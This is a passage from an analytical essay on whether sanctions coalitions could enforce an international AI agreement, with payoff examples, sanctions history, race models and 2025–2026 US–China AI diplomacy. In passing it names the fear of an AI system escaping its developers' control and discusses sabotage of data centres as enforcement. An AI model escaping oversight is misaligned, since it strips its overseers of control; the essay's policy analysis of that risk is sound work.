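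These results rest on few cases, since organisations backed the main sender in only 24. By Drezner's coefficients, with the target's losses held equal, a coalition with such backing did better than a lone sender if cooperation was at least modest, and worse if there was little cooperation.

Bapat and Morgan (2009) repeated the comparison with the TIES data in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, and this time multilateral sanctions were more likely to change the target's policy. *New Data Suggests Multilateral Sanctions Often Outperform Unilateral Ones*, a summary of their article, adds that the advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution was involved.

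The target can split the coalition more easily when the dispute covers more than one issue. If the dispute is only about how much computing power a producer may use, any concession moves the outcome closer to what every sender wants. If the senders also have demands about tariffs, the target can satisfy some senders on tariffs and concede nothing on computing power.

The two datasets still disagree about coalitions in general, but institutional support matters in both. An AI agreement with its own secretariat and a single rule to enforce would be more like the coalitions that held than like the grain embargo. Acting alone is also less feasible than it was for the United States in most of Drezner's cases, because few states could hurt a central AI producer enough by themselves.

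### What equal sharing would require

Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023), in *Brothers in Arms*, estimated how unevenly coalition members bore the costs of the sanctions on Iran from 2012 and on Russia from 2014. They estimated how much the sanctions had raised trade costs in each sector, then used the results in a model of world trade covering 141 countries or regions. They also calculated the payments that would leave every member with the same percentage loss.

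| | Iran, 2012 | Russia, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries imposing sanctions | 36 | 37 |
| Target's loss | 1.9% | 1.44% |
| Average member's loss | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Members that lost most | Greece, South Korea, Turkey | Lithuania, Estonia, Ukraine |
| Fund needed to equalise losses | $2.9 billion | $4.9 billion |
| American contribution | $1.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Largest payment received, as a share of GDP | Greece, 0.15% | Lithuania, 0.65% |

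The sums are small for a coalition of rich countries, although the Russian total has a standard error of $1.8 billion. In a release on idw, a German science news service, Hinz likened the costs to NATO spending and said that a balancing mechanism could make coalitions more durable. Equal sharing also requires larger transfers than credibility does. In the example with six governments, each would end up with a cost of 15 and the exposed member would receive 25, although a little over 10 is enough to keep it in the coalition.

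Acting together increased the damage that coalition members did to Iran by 20 percent and to Russia by 12 percent. Members that joined others against Russia lost slightly less than they would have alone, partly because they made similar goods themselves. Those that joined others against Iran lost more, because they all needed oil from the same remaining suppliers. Norway, which sold some of that oil, had a net gain.

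An AI boycott would probably resemble the Iranian case. Members that gave up American chips would compete for the few alternatives, and each new member would raise the price for the rest. A member that made the alternatives would profit, and its government could afford to pay into a fund.

Cost doesn't explain every absence from a coalition, however. By these estimates, China could have raised Iran's loss by 75 percent at a cost of 0.03 percent of its own income. Beijing stayed out for political reasons that compensation for lost trade would not have changed.

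The model assumes that workers move freely between industries and that every market clears, so it leaves out unemployment and shortages, which are much of what an exposed government fears. The estimates also predate the much harsher sanctions of 2022.

### The right to consult

Since 1945, *Article 50* of the UN Charter has given any state with "special economic problems" caused by Security Council measures the right to consult the Council about a solution, but it does not entitle the state to money.

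The 1990 sanctions on Iraq were the main test of Article 50 of the UN Charter. According to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 669*, 21 states, including Jordan, asked for help under the article. The Council passed the requests to its sanctions committee, which asked other member states to support them. Aid depended on what other governments chose to give, but it did reach some of Iraq's neighbours. Drezner cites the payments to Jordan and Turkey as an example of how side payments hold a coalition together.

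Developing countries were still asking for something firmer in October 1999, nine years after the Iraq sanctions began. United Nations (1999) records China telling a UN committee that these countries thought the UN was obliged to set up a trust fund and a permanent consultation mechanism for states hurt by sanctions.

### Exemptions and the oil price cap

The European Union has relied more on exemptions than on payments. Its sanctions legally require the approval of every member, even one whose trade with the target hardly matters.

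In June 2022 the EU agreed to ban Russian oil. Buyers had until December to stop importing crude by sea and until February 2023 for refined products. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which are landlocked and relied on a Soviet-era pipeline, could keep importing through it with no fixed end date. Hungary had also asked for money to convert its refineries.

The Czech Republic used the time under its exemption to expand a pipeline route from Italy, and it stopped needing Russian crude in 2025. Hungary and Slovakia kept buying it. When an exemption has no end date, each government can decide whether to prepare for losing it.

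Unlike compensation, an exemption also weakens the sanctions. Suppose the exposed member in the example cut its cost from 40 to 25 by continuing to sell some of its components. It would then take part, but if the target's loss fell from 100 to 55, the target would rather bear the sanctions than comply at a cost of 60. The EU's pipeline exemption weakened its sanctions less than this, because most of the Russian oil the EU bought came by sea.

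The price cap dealt with a cost that all the senders shared. If Russian oil had disappeared from the world market, prices would have jumped everywhere. From December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia therefore let their companies ship and insure Russian crude for buyers in other countries, but only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The cap also preserved business that Greek, Cypriot and Maltese shipowners would have lost under a full ban.

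Oil kept flowing under the price cap, as the coalition intended, and this spared the senders a large cost. But Russia assembled a fleet of old tankers that didn't need Western insurers, and sold much of its oil above the cap. In September 2025 the EU and Britain lowered their cap to $47.60 a barrel without the United States.

### Belgium and the frozen assets

The clearest recent demand for compensation came from Belgium. Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for financial institutions, has about €185 billion of the roughly €210 billion in Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. In 2025 the European Commission proposed using the money to fund a loan that Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations.

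Prime Minister Bart De Wever feared that Russia would sue or retaliate, or that Euroclear might have to return the money at short notice. The sum was close to a third of Belgium's annual output. He refused to agree unless the other EU members shared the risk through binding guarantees and also used the Russian assets held in their own countries.

Most of the other governments supported the loan, but several objected to an unlimited guarantee. At a summit in December 2025 they dropped the plan and agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly, with Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic exempt from the cost. A few days earlier the EU had frozen the assets indefinitely, so it no longer had to renew the freeze by unanimous vote every six months.

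Belgium asked for protection against a loss that might never happen but could have been ruinous, and a fund based on average trade losses would not have covered it. The case is an imperfect test of sanctions, since the assets were already frozen and the dispute was about what to do with them. Still, it shows that governments with a shared goal refused to take on one member's risk after the crisis had begun.

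### What an AI coalition would have to cover

The losses would depend on whether a member bought from the violator or sold to it.

| What the member gives up | What it loses | Compensation that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the violator's chips | New computing capacity | Reserved capacity in other members' data centres |
| Using its cloud services and models | The cost of switching, and disruption to firms and public services | Money, and access to other members' models |
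| Selling it chipmaking tools or components | Export income, and customers who may not come back | Guaranteed purchases, or a payment for each lost sale |
| Anything the violator cuts off in retaliation | Hard to predict | A guarantee up to an agreed ceiling |

Money compensates poorly for lost chips while chips are scarce. A government that received a billion dollars for lost processors might find nobody able to sell it replacements, so coalition members with spare computing capacity would have to promise in advance to share some of it.

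A payment that covers a member's actual losses would repeat the Hungarian problem, since the member would have less reason to find other suppliers or customers. A fixed sum based on trade in the year the agreement was signed avoids this, because a member that had reduced its dependence by the time of a violation would keep the difference.

### Paying before the violation

The members could wait for a violation and then negotiate, as the EU did over the Russian assets. By then the chance that sanctions bring compliance would have dropped from 0.2 to 0.05, as in the finished-project example, so each of the six governments would accept a cost of only 0.05 × 100 + 10 = 15. No deal would be possible, because the exposed member needs more than 25 to take part and the other five would pay at most 5 each, or 25 in total.

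The target can work this out beforehand, so a promise to arrange compensation later doesn't make the threat credible.

Suppose instead that each of the five deposits 6 when the agreement is signed, to be returned when it expires if nobody has broken the rules. After a violation, the exposed member collects the whole 30 if it imposes sanctions. This reduces its net cost to 10, which is below 15, so it imposes them. The others have already paid their deposits, so they compare only the 10 that sanctions cost them with 15, and they impose sanctions too. The target expects this and keeps the rules, and the five get their deposits back.

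The agreement would have to bar members from voting to withdraw their deposits. After a violation, each of the five expects −11 from going ahead with sanctions, counting its deposit, and −10 if they all back down and recover their deposits. If they could vote to recover the deposits, the deposits would therefore make the threat little more credible than a promise would.

Deposits could also discourage free-riding. In the example, a member saves 6 by quietly dropping out, so a further deposit of 7 would be enough to keep it in the coalition if, after a violation, the deposit were returned only to members that impose the sanctions.

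Legislatures dislike setting money aside for a crisis that may never come, and some would refuse. But they would probably find a deposit of known size easier to approve than the unlimited guarantee Belgium wanted, especially while the producers were still following the rules and the chance of losing the money looked small.

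## How the perceived stakes of AI change the willingness to bear costs

How much money a legislature will set aside for enforcement depends on what it thinks a violation would lead to. The running example puts the sender's stake at 100, but some officials and AI developers expect AI to determine which states hold power, or even whether humanity survives. A government that believes this should accept sanctions costs it would refuse in a dispute over tariffs. If the target shares this belief, it will also endure more before giving in.

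### Losing a race and suffering a catastrophe

A government fears losing a race if it thinks a rival's lead in AI would bring military or economic power it could never match. It fears a catastrophe if it thinks an AI system, whoever built it, could do immense harm to everyone, for example by escaping its developers' control.

The belief that AI determines how powerful states are tends to raise the stakes for both the sender and the target, because a lead is relative and a violator that stops gives up roughly what its rivals gain. Relative gains work in much the same way in Drezner's account. Fear of an AI catastrophe also raises the sender's stake, but a catastrophe would hurt the violator too, so a target that shares the fear has less to lose by stopping.

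### Doubling the stakes

In the running example, sanctions cost the sender 40 and the target 100. The table assumes that the target knows the sender's numbers.

| Whose stake doubles | Sender's stake | Target's stake | Is the threat genuine? | Does the target concede? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 60 | No, since 30 < 40 | No |
| Sender's only | 200 | 60 | Yes, since 50 > 40 | Yes, since 60 < 100 |
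| Target's only | 100 | 120 | No, since 30 < 40 | No |
| Both | 200 | 120 | Yes, since 50 > 40 | No, since 120 > 100 |

A sender wins a concession only when its own stakes rise a lot and the target's don't. If both sides' stakes double, the target refuses even though it fully believes the threat, and the sender imposes sanctions. Even with doubled stakes, the sender does better to back down if the chance of success falls below 0.15, as it may against a target whose stakes have also doubled.

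If both stakes grow by the same factor, the threat works only when that factor is between 1.5 and about 1.67. The sender won't act if the factor is smaller, and the target won't yield if it is larger.

Higher stakes also change what sanctions cost. Importing states that boycott the violator give up its chips and models, which hurts them more if they think AI decides power. If the cost of the boycott doubles to 80, their threat is empty again, since 50 is less than 80. A state that sells the violator chipmaking tools and doesn't rely on its AI is in a better position, because its cost is mostly lost sales. The violator's loss also grows with the value of computing power. If half of its loss of 100 comes from missing chips and that half doubles, the total rises to 150. Complying, which costs 120, is then the better choice once the chance of sanctions exceeds 0.8.

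Brinkmanship becomes more dangerous when both sides' stakes double. The sender's critical risk rises from 0.22 to 0.35 and the target's from 0.15 to 0.30. The sender could still outlast the target, but it might have to let the chance of a total rupture reach 30 percent.

### When the target fears the same catastrophe

Suppose the sender thinks the target's project has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost each state 1,000. Its expected loss is 100, which raises its stake from 100 to 200. The target's response depends on its own estimate of the danger:

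- If it thinks the project is safe, stopping still costs it 60, and it concedes once the chance of sanctions exceeds 0.6.
- If it puts the chance of disaster at 4 percent, it expects to lose 40 by going ahead. Stopping costs it only 20, so a 0.2 chance of sanctions is enough.
- If its estimate is above 6 percent, it stops without being threatened.

Persuading the target that its AI project is dangerous may achieve more than harsher sanctions, and it costs the sender much less. Joint testing of models could help persuade the target, if it trusts the results.

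This reasoning assumes that nobody else would go ahead. Suppose the target agrees that the risk is 10 percent, but would lose 120 by falling behind a rival that kept building. The rival's project adds a 10 percent risk of its own. The target's results are:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Target stops** | 0 | −220 |
| **Target continues** | −40 | −200 |

The target stops if its rival stops and continues if its rival continues. This is an assurance game, in which both states would be better off if both stopped but neither wants to stop alone. Even when the rival continues, a 0.2 chance of sanctions would be enough to make the target stop. But if the target put the risk from each project at 4 percent, it would lose 80 by stopping alone, and the chance of sanctions would have to exceed 0.8 to make it stop.

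An American threat over a Chinese violation, or the reverse, would therefore be far more persuasive if inspectors could show that the country making the threat was keeping to the same limits.

### Why fear of losing leads to risk

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. More safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e = 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

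Take two teams that know the gap between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − gap, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − gap. Letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e). The follower therefore overtakes if e × s is greater than the gap. To prevent this, the leader can't choose a safety level higher than gap/e. The chance of disaster is then:

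| Leader's advantage | Low enmity (0.25) | Medium enmity (0.5) | Total enmity (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The leader takes more risk when its lead is small and when its rival would hate to lose. In the fuller model, where teams may not know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and, surprisingly, better information about capabilities also increase the danger. An AI agreement that reveals how far each state has got without effectively limiting what it does next could therefore make the race more dangerous.

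The effect of sanctions depends on whether they hit the leader or the follower. At medium enmity (0.5), denying chips to the follower and widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Sanctions on the leader that narrow the gap to 0.1 raise the chance to 80 percent. But sanctions may also increase enmity, and if it rises to 1 while the gap widens to 0.4, the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent.

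In this model, the leader always uses its spare advantage for safety because the model gives it no other use. A real government might use a longer lead to pull further ahead. The model also has a single race with a single winner, which amounts to assuming that AI decides everything.

### Whether a lead decides who holds power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case that the perceived stakes of AI could make states more willing to bear costs. AI that greatly surpasses humans might give one state an overwhelming military advantage. Rivals have reason to fear a project to build such AI, because they may be dominated if the project succeeds and everyone may suffer if its developers lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data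 centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

States ready to bomb a data centre would presumably accept lost exports as well. But the same reasoning implies that the target would be equally determined, because it must think the project is worth the risk of attack. Sanctions could still be useful early, while the project is small and before anyone considers force.

Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), gives reasons to doubt that being first matters so much. He argues that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, shifted power mainly towards the states that spread them most widely through their economies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI's effects to arrive over decades because organisations adopt it slowly.

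Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development. If it can, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide. If progress still depends on how fast laboratories, factories and armies can work, rivals have time to catch up. The effect of sanctions depends more on what the governments involved believe than on who is right. A government that holds Ding's view gives up little by accepting a limit on frontier training, as long as it can keep using the AI it has. An agreement that left ordinary uses alone would therefore reduce what the target has at stake.

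### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials mostly speak of a race. In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its AI plan *Winning the Race* and named global dominance as the goal. China's State Council put more weight on adoption in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, setting a target of more than 70 percent penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

The two governments have also begun to talk about dangers they share. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. At the summit in Washington that followed, Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super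 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits".

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the United States and China left much of the design of their AI incident channel open, including which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

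Bessent set out a broader agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They scheduled the next round for 27 November (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). If Chinese and American experts agreed on what makes a model dangerous, their governments would move closer to the case in which the target fears the same catastrophe.

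On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". No written statement from the talks included the military agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

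These steps are modest evidence that both governments fear an accident, because so far each has given up little to take them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he opposed any rules that would "stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If an official sees his country's lead as its protection against catastrophe, fear of catastrophe makes him less willing to accept limits on his own country.

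The pressure on Chinese AI companies continued alongside the talks. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry protested against the new limits on renting computing power abroad and against US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In the race model, this combination of a small gap and high enmity is dangerous.

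Opinion within the United States varies. On 22 November Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. If her view prevailed in Congress, an American government might comply with an agreement for its own reasons and would care more about a Chinese violation.

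### Selling chips while claiming that AI is decisive

Economists infer what people value from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. Washington has decided to let Nvidia sell H20 and H200 chips to China, with the government taking a share of the revenue. Those decisions seem to contradict its claim that AI leadership is vital.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a sale gives up only part of a lead. Suppose Washington values its lead at 200 and thinks that a batch of older chips would shorten it by 5 percent. The sale gives up 10 in value, so it makes sense if revenue and Chinese minerals are worth 15. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, and an official who believes that will think such sales do little harm. Others in the administration argued that sales keep China dependent on American technology,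 in which case selling would protect the lead.

A target can still learn from the sales, because a government decides whether to impose sanctions one violation at a time and gives more weight to what it would lose from that violation than to the value of the whole lead. If Washington is willing to trade away a batch of chips worth 10, Beijing can infer that Washington might overlook a small breach in return for a similar gain. Threats against large violations lose less credibility.

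These choices are also made by different officials. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. A foreign government trying to estimate how much the United States has at stake may learn more from knowing which official will decide than from any strategy document.

Beijing's choices are just as hard to interpret. It held its companies back from buying H200 chips that were legally available, accepting less computing power now in return for a stronger domestic industry later. A government that expected the next two years to decide the AI race would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing may therefore think it has time, or it may have counted on rented and smuggled chips to fill the gap. Either way, it has shown that it will accept a loss to become harder to coerce.

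### What voters will put up with

Democratic governments also have to keep their voters' support while sanctions last. In polls after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Associated Press and the NORC research centre asked Americans whether the bigger priority should be sanctioning Russia as effectively as possible or limiting damage to the American economy.

| 2022 | Sanction Russia effectively | Limit damage to the economy |
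|---|---|---|
| March | 55% | 42% |
| April | 51% | 45% |
| May | 45% | 51% |

The majority reversed within two months, as fuel and food prices rose. The war had not become less serious, so the fall in support probably reflects the cost of living more than a change in what Americans thought was at stake.

Support for limits on AI looks stronger. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But slower progress is an abstract loss for most people. The pollsters did not ask whether respondents would give up AI tools they already used at work to punish another country's violation.

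Public fear of AI would raise the sender's stake most after a visible accident. If the accident happened in the target country, the public there might also want the project stopped, and the sender would need less support for sanctions at home. If only the sender's side were harmed, its voters would be angry but the target's stake would not change. Judging by the Russian precedent, voters in the coalition might then accept an expensive boycott for only a few months.

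## Threats against the United States, China and the Netherlands

If voters will tolerate an expensive boycott for only a few months, a coalition can't spend those months arguing about who decides that a producer broke the rules and what should happen next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that tries to settle these questions in advance. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks an AI far smarter than humans would probably kill everyone.

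### What proposed agreements threaten

The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than some developers used for near-frontier models in mid-2025. Runs above 10²² need approval. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs by consensus. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

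The draft does not exclude an accused member from consensus decisions, so the Council couldn't find the United States in violation without its agreement. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes the same gap in the nuclear regime, where states with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

The draft partly avoids this problem. Any party with credible evidence of a serious violation may take Protective Actions on its own, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other means, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The United States and China could therefore punish each other without permission, but they can already do most of this.

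Taken literally, the draft also protects a state that bombs a data centre more than one that restricts trade. The parties promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions, but the draft treats sanctions as a step before those actions, so the promise does not cover them. This may be a drafting accident, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and strikes together as permitted measures. The promise should cover sanctions too, because retaliation could account for most of a sender's costs.

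Council members pay for the coalition's regular budget, but the articles on disputes and enforcement contain no rule for sharing the cost of sanctions. The Council could ask the Netherlands or South Korea to give up sales without giving it a vote or the compensation that might keep it in the coalition. However, the draft allows the Council to add states with particular leverage over AI, which would give them both a vote and a veto.

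Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. The sender would lose very little by flipping a switch, so the target would have good reason to believe the threat. But the target would have to trust the sender not to use the switch in a quarrel over Taiwan.

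*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a penalty that needs no sanctions, in which a country caught advancing in secret returns to the race it would have faced without an agreement. The chance of catching it is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of discoveries per month and w is the number of months it needs to break out. For the country that is behind, w is 12, and an m of only about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months, is enough to make cheating no better than complying. A cheater would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

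A government that fears one successful breakout would want much better odds. Cutting the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent takes about 0.19 discoveries per month, six times as many. Each country also has to pay for monitoring and will join only if the agreement is still worth more to it than the race. The penalty is credible because a country that sees its rival cheat has little reason to keep holding back. But imposing it ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure.

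*The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to enforce an agreement, especially by force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to punish others. This is reasonable to expect of the United States and China, which would give up a great deal by signing. It is less reasonable to expect of a country with no frontier developers, which could give up little by signing and still be unwilling to lose its chip supply.

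Sanctions may also lose force over time. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be controlled. If dangerous training needs less computing power each year, more actors can violate the agreement, and each enforcement policy eventually reaches what they call its breaking point. A threat to withhold new chips would do little to deter a producer that could do the forbidden training on chips it already had.

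### The United States and the Greenland tariffs

The best recent test of whether allies would threaten the United States began on 17 January 2026, when Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs. The tariffs would start at 10 percent on 1 February and rise to 25 percent by June unless Denmark gave up Greenland, according to Invezz's *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?* (2026). The targets were Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland. DW reports that they had sent a few military representatives to Greenland in solidarity with Denmark.

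The EU had two main ways to retaliate. One was a package of tariffs on American goods that it had adopted in July 2025 and suspended after a trade deal with Trump. The Brussels think tank Bruegel describes surcharges of 10 to 30 percent on €95 billion of imports (other accounts say €93 billion), excluding products for which the EU depends on the United States. The surcharges would come to between €9.5 billion and €28.5 billion a year if trade stayed the same. The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland* adds that the list targeted goods from Republican-led states.

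This threat was narrow, designed to limit Europe's own losses, and easy to carry out. The suspension was due to expire on 7 February, so the tariffs would take effect unless the EU extended it. A government reluctant to confront Washington could have let the date pass, an option that a diplomat quoted by Euronews (2026) called "passive retaliation".

The other option was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU respond to economic coercion, possibly by shutting American companies out of its single market. It needs a qualified majority of member states, so one government can't block it. The EU had never used it. France wanted to, but at an emergency meeting on 18 January the member states chose to try diplomacy first, according to Euronews' *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution* (2026). The next day Chancellor Merz said that Europeans wanted to avoid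 escalation if possible, but were able to retaliate.

Trump retreated that same week. IENE's *Greenland Galvanizes Europe to Confront New US Reality* (2026) reports that at Davos, within a few hours, he ruled out taking Greenland by force and then dropped the tariffs. Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) notes that he dropped them only "for now", amid talk of a compromise.

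The European countermeasures plausibly contributed to the retreat. They were specific and had a set date, and Trump withdrew before it arrived. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said afterwards that they had stayed on the table throughout. But Trump also gave up military force at the same time, which a tariff package doesn't easily explain, and a compromise over Greenland would have given him a separate reason to stop. The sequence of events alone doesn't show how much each of these mattered. DW leaves open whether the EU would have used its strongest measures if he had persisted.

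Even if the threat worked, four things would make it harder to repeat over an AI violation:

- Trump only had to refrain from imposing tariffs that hadn't started. A producer might have to abandon a project it had already paid for.
- The Anti-Coercion Instrument is for economic blackmail, and training a forbidden model isn't blackmail. The EU would probably need another legal basis to punish the violation itself, though the instrument could help if Washington threatened tariffs to stop European sanctions.
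- Europe could leave the goods it needed off its tariff list. It would have trouble doing the same in a boycott of American AI, because the chips and models it needs most are the ones that matter to the dispute.
- European governments also rely on Washington for NATO and for support to Ukraine, as they did in January.

A threat against American companies might be better. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and safety testing before release. A company could comply without Washington's approval, and a government that enforced the rule would lose only the products of companies that refused.

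The rule would be much less useful against a forbidden training run. A company might accept an audit to keep its European customers, but it would probably give them up for a while if it expected the new model to be decisive. Washington could also treat the rule as an attack on American business. Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, and his government could respond with tariffs.

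The United States could also commit to punishing its own violators. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years and let the government withdraw a company's authorisation to operate. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill remains in committee. If the administration enforced it, such a law would spare other countries the cost of punishing American companies.

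### China and demands that an adversary might accept

The United States is the government most likely to threaten China over AI, and it has the most useful measures to threaten it with. It could tighten its limits on China's access to chips and rented computing power at little direct cost, as long as other buyers want the same chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control chipmaking tools, memory and fabrication, but they would lose sales by restricting them and have less reason than the United States to want China weakened.

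Retaliation is the larger cost for all of them, since China could slow its rare earth deliveries again. Washington would also risk its recent trade gains. The Straits Times reports that a new Board of Trade will choose $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction for tariff cuts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to keep the trade truce that expires in January.

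Beijing would readily believe an American threat to tighten chip controls, since Washington tightened them days before the Shenzhen summit, but it would be less ready to believe that compliance would bring relief. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that "proper" restrictions would be in place, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If China expects those controls whatever it does about an AI agreement, they give it no reason to comply.

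The size of the demand is therefore especially important. The demands below run from the easiest for China to accept to the hardest:

| Demand | What China would give up | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Some speed in military planning | Agreed in November 2026, according to Bessent, with no public means of checking |
| Report serious AI incidents | Some secrecy about accidents | Agreed in principle, with the details open |
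| Give notice of large training runs | Secrecy about its progress | Possible if the United States does the same |
| Admit inspectors to large data centres | Secrecy about its hardware and customers | Difficult, and only if American sites are open too |
| Stop a frontier project while American developers continue | Its chance of catching up | Refusal |

MIRI's Summary proposes a similar progression. It begins with a joint promise not to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, moves to advance notice of major training runs, and ends with verifiable limits on training. The second stage also includes communication channels between senior officials, and the United States and China have agreed to set one up for serious AI incidents.

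The agreement on military decisions required a real commitment from Beijing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. But no public evidence links the agreement to the new chip rule, and Xi called for human control at the summit. The agreement looks more like the result of a shared interest than of a successful threat, and it is useful mainly as evidence of what China will accept.

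The most promising demands apply equally to both countries. In the earlier example of allies and adversaries, an adversary that gave up something worth 50 counted it as a loss of 90, because it also minded the sender's gain of 50. If the sender accepts a limit under which it loses 50 and the target gains 50, those gains and losses cancel out.

Equal rules can have unequal effects. A cap that froze both countries at their current levels would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would probably see it as a one-sided concession. Notification and inspection would affect the two countries more equally, but even these could reveal more about the country that is behind, or about the one that hides more of its computing power.

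### The Netherlands and ASML

The Netherlands is central to AI production because ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would have to approve sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, so the most likely Dutch violation would be an unapproved export.

The Netherlands has already given way once on such an export. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes the American campaign, drawing on sources familiar with it. The campaign began in 2018, after the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell its most advanced machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale outright. Their rules could require a licence for a foreign product if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value,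 but an audit found that the American parts in ASML's machine made up less than that.

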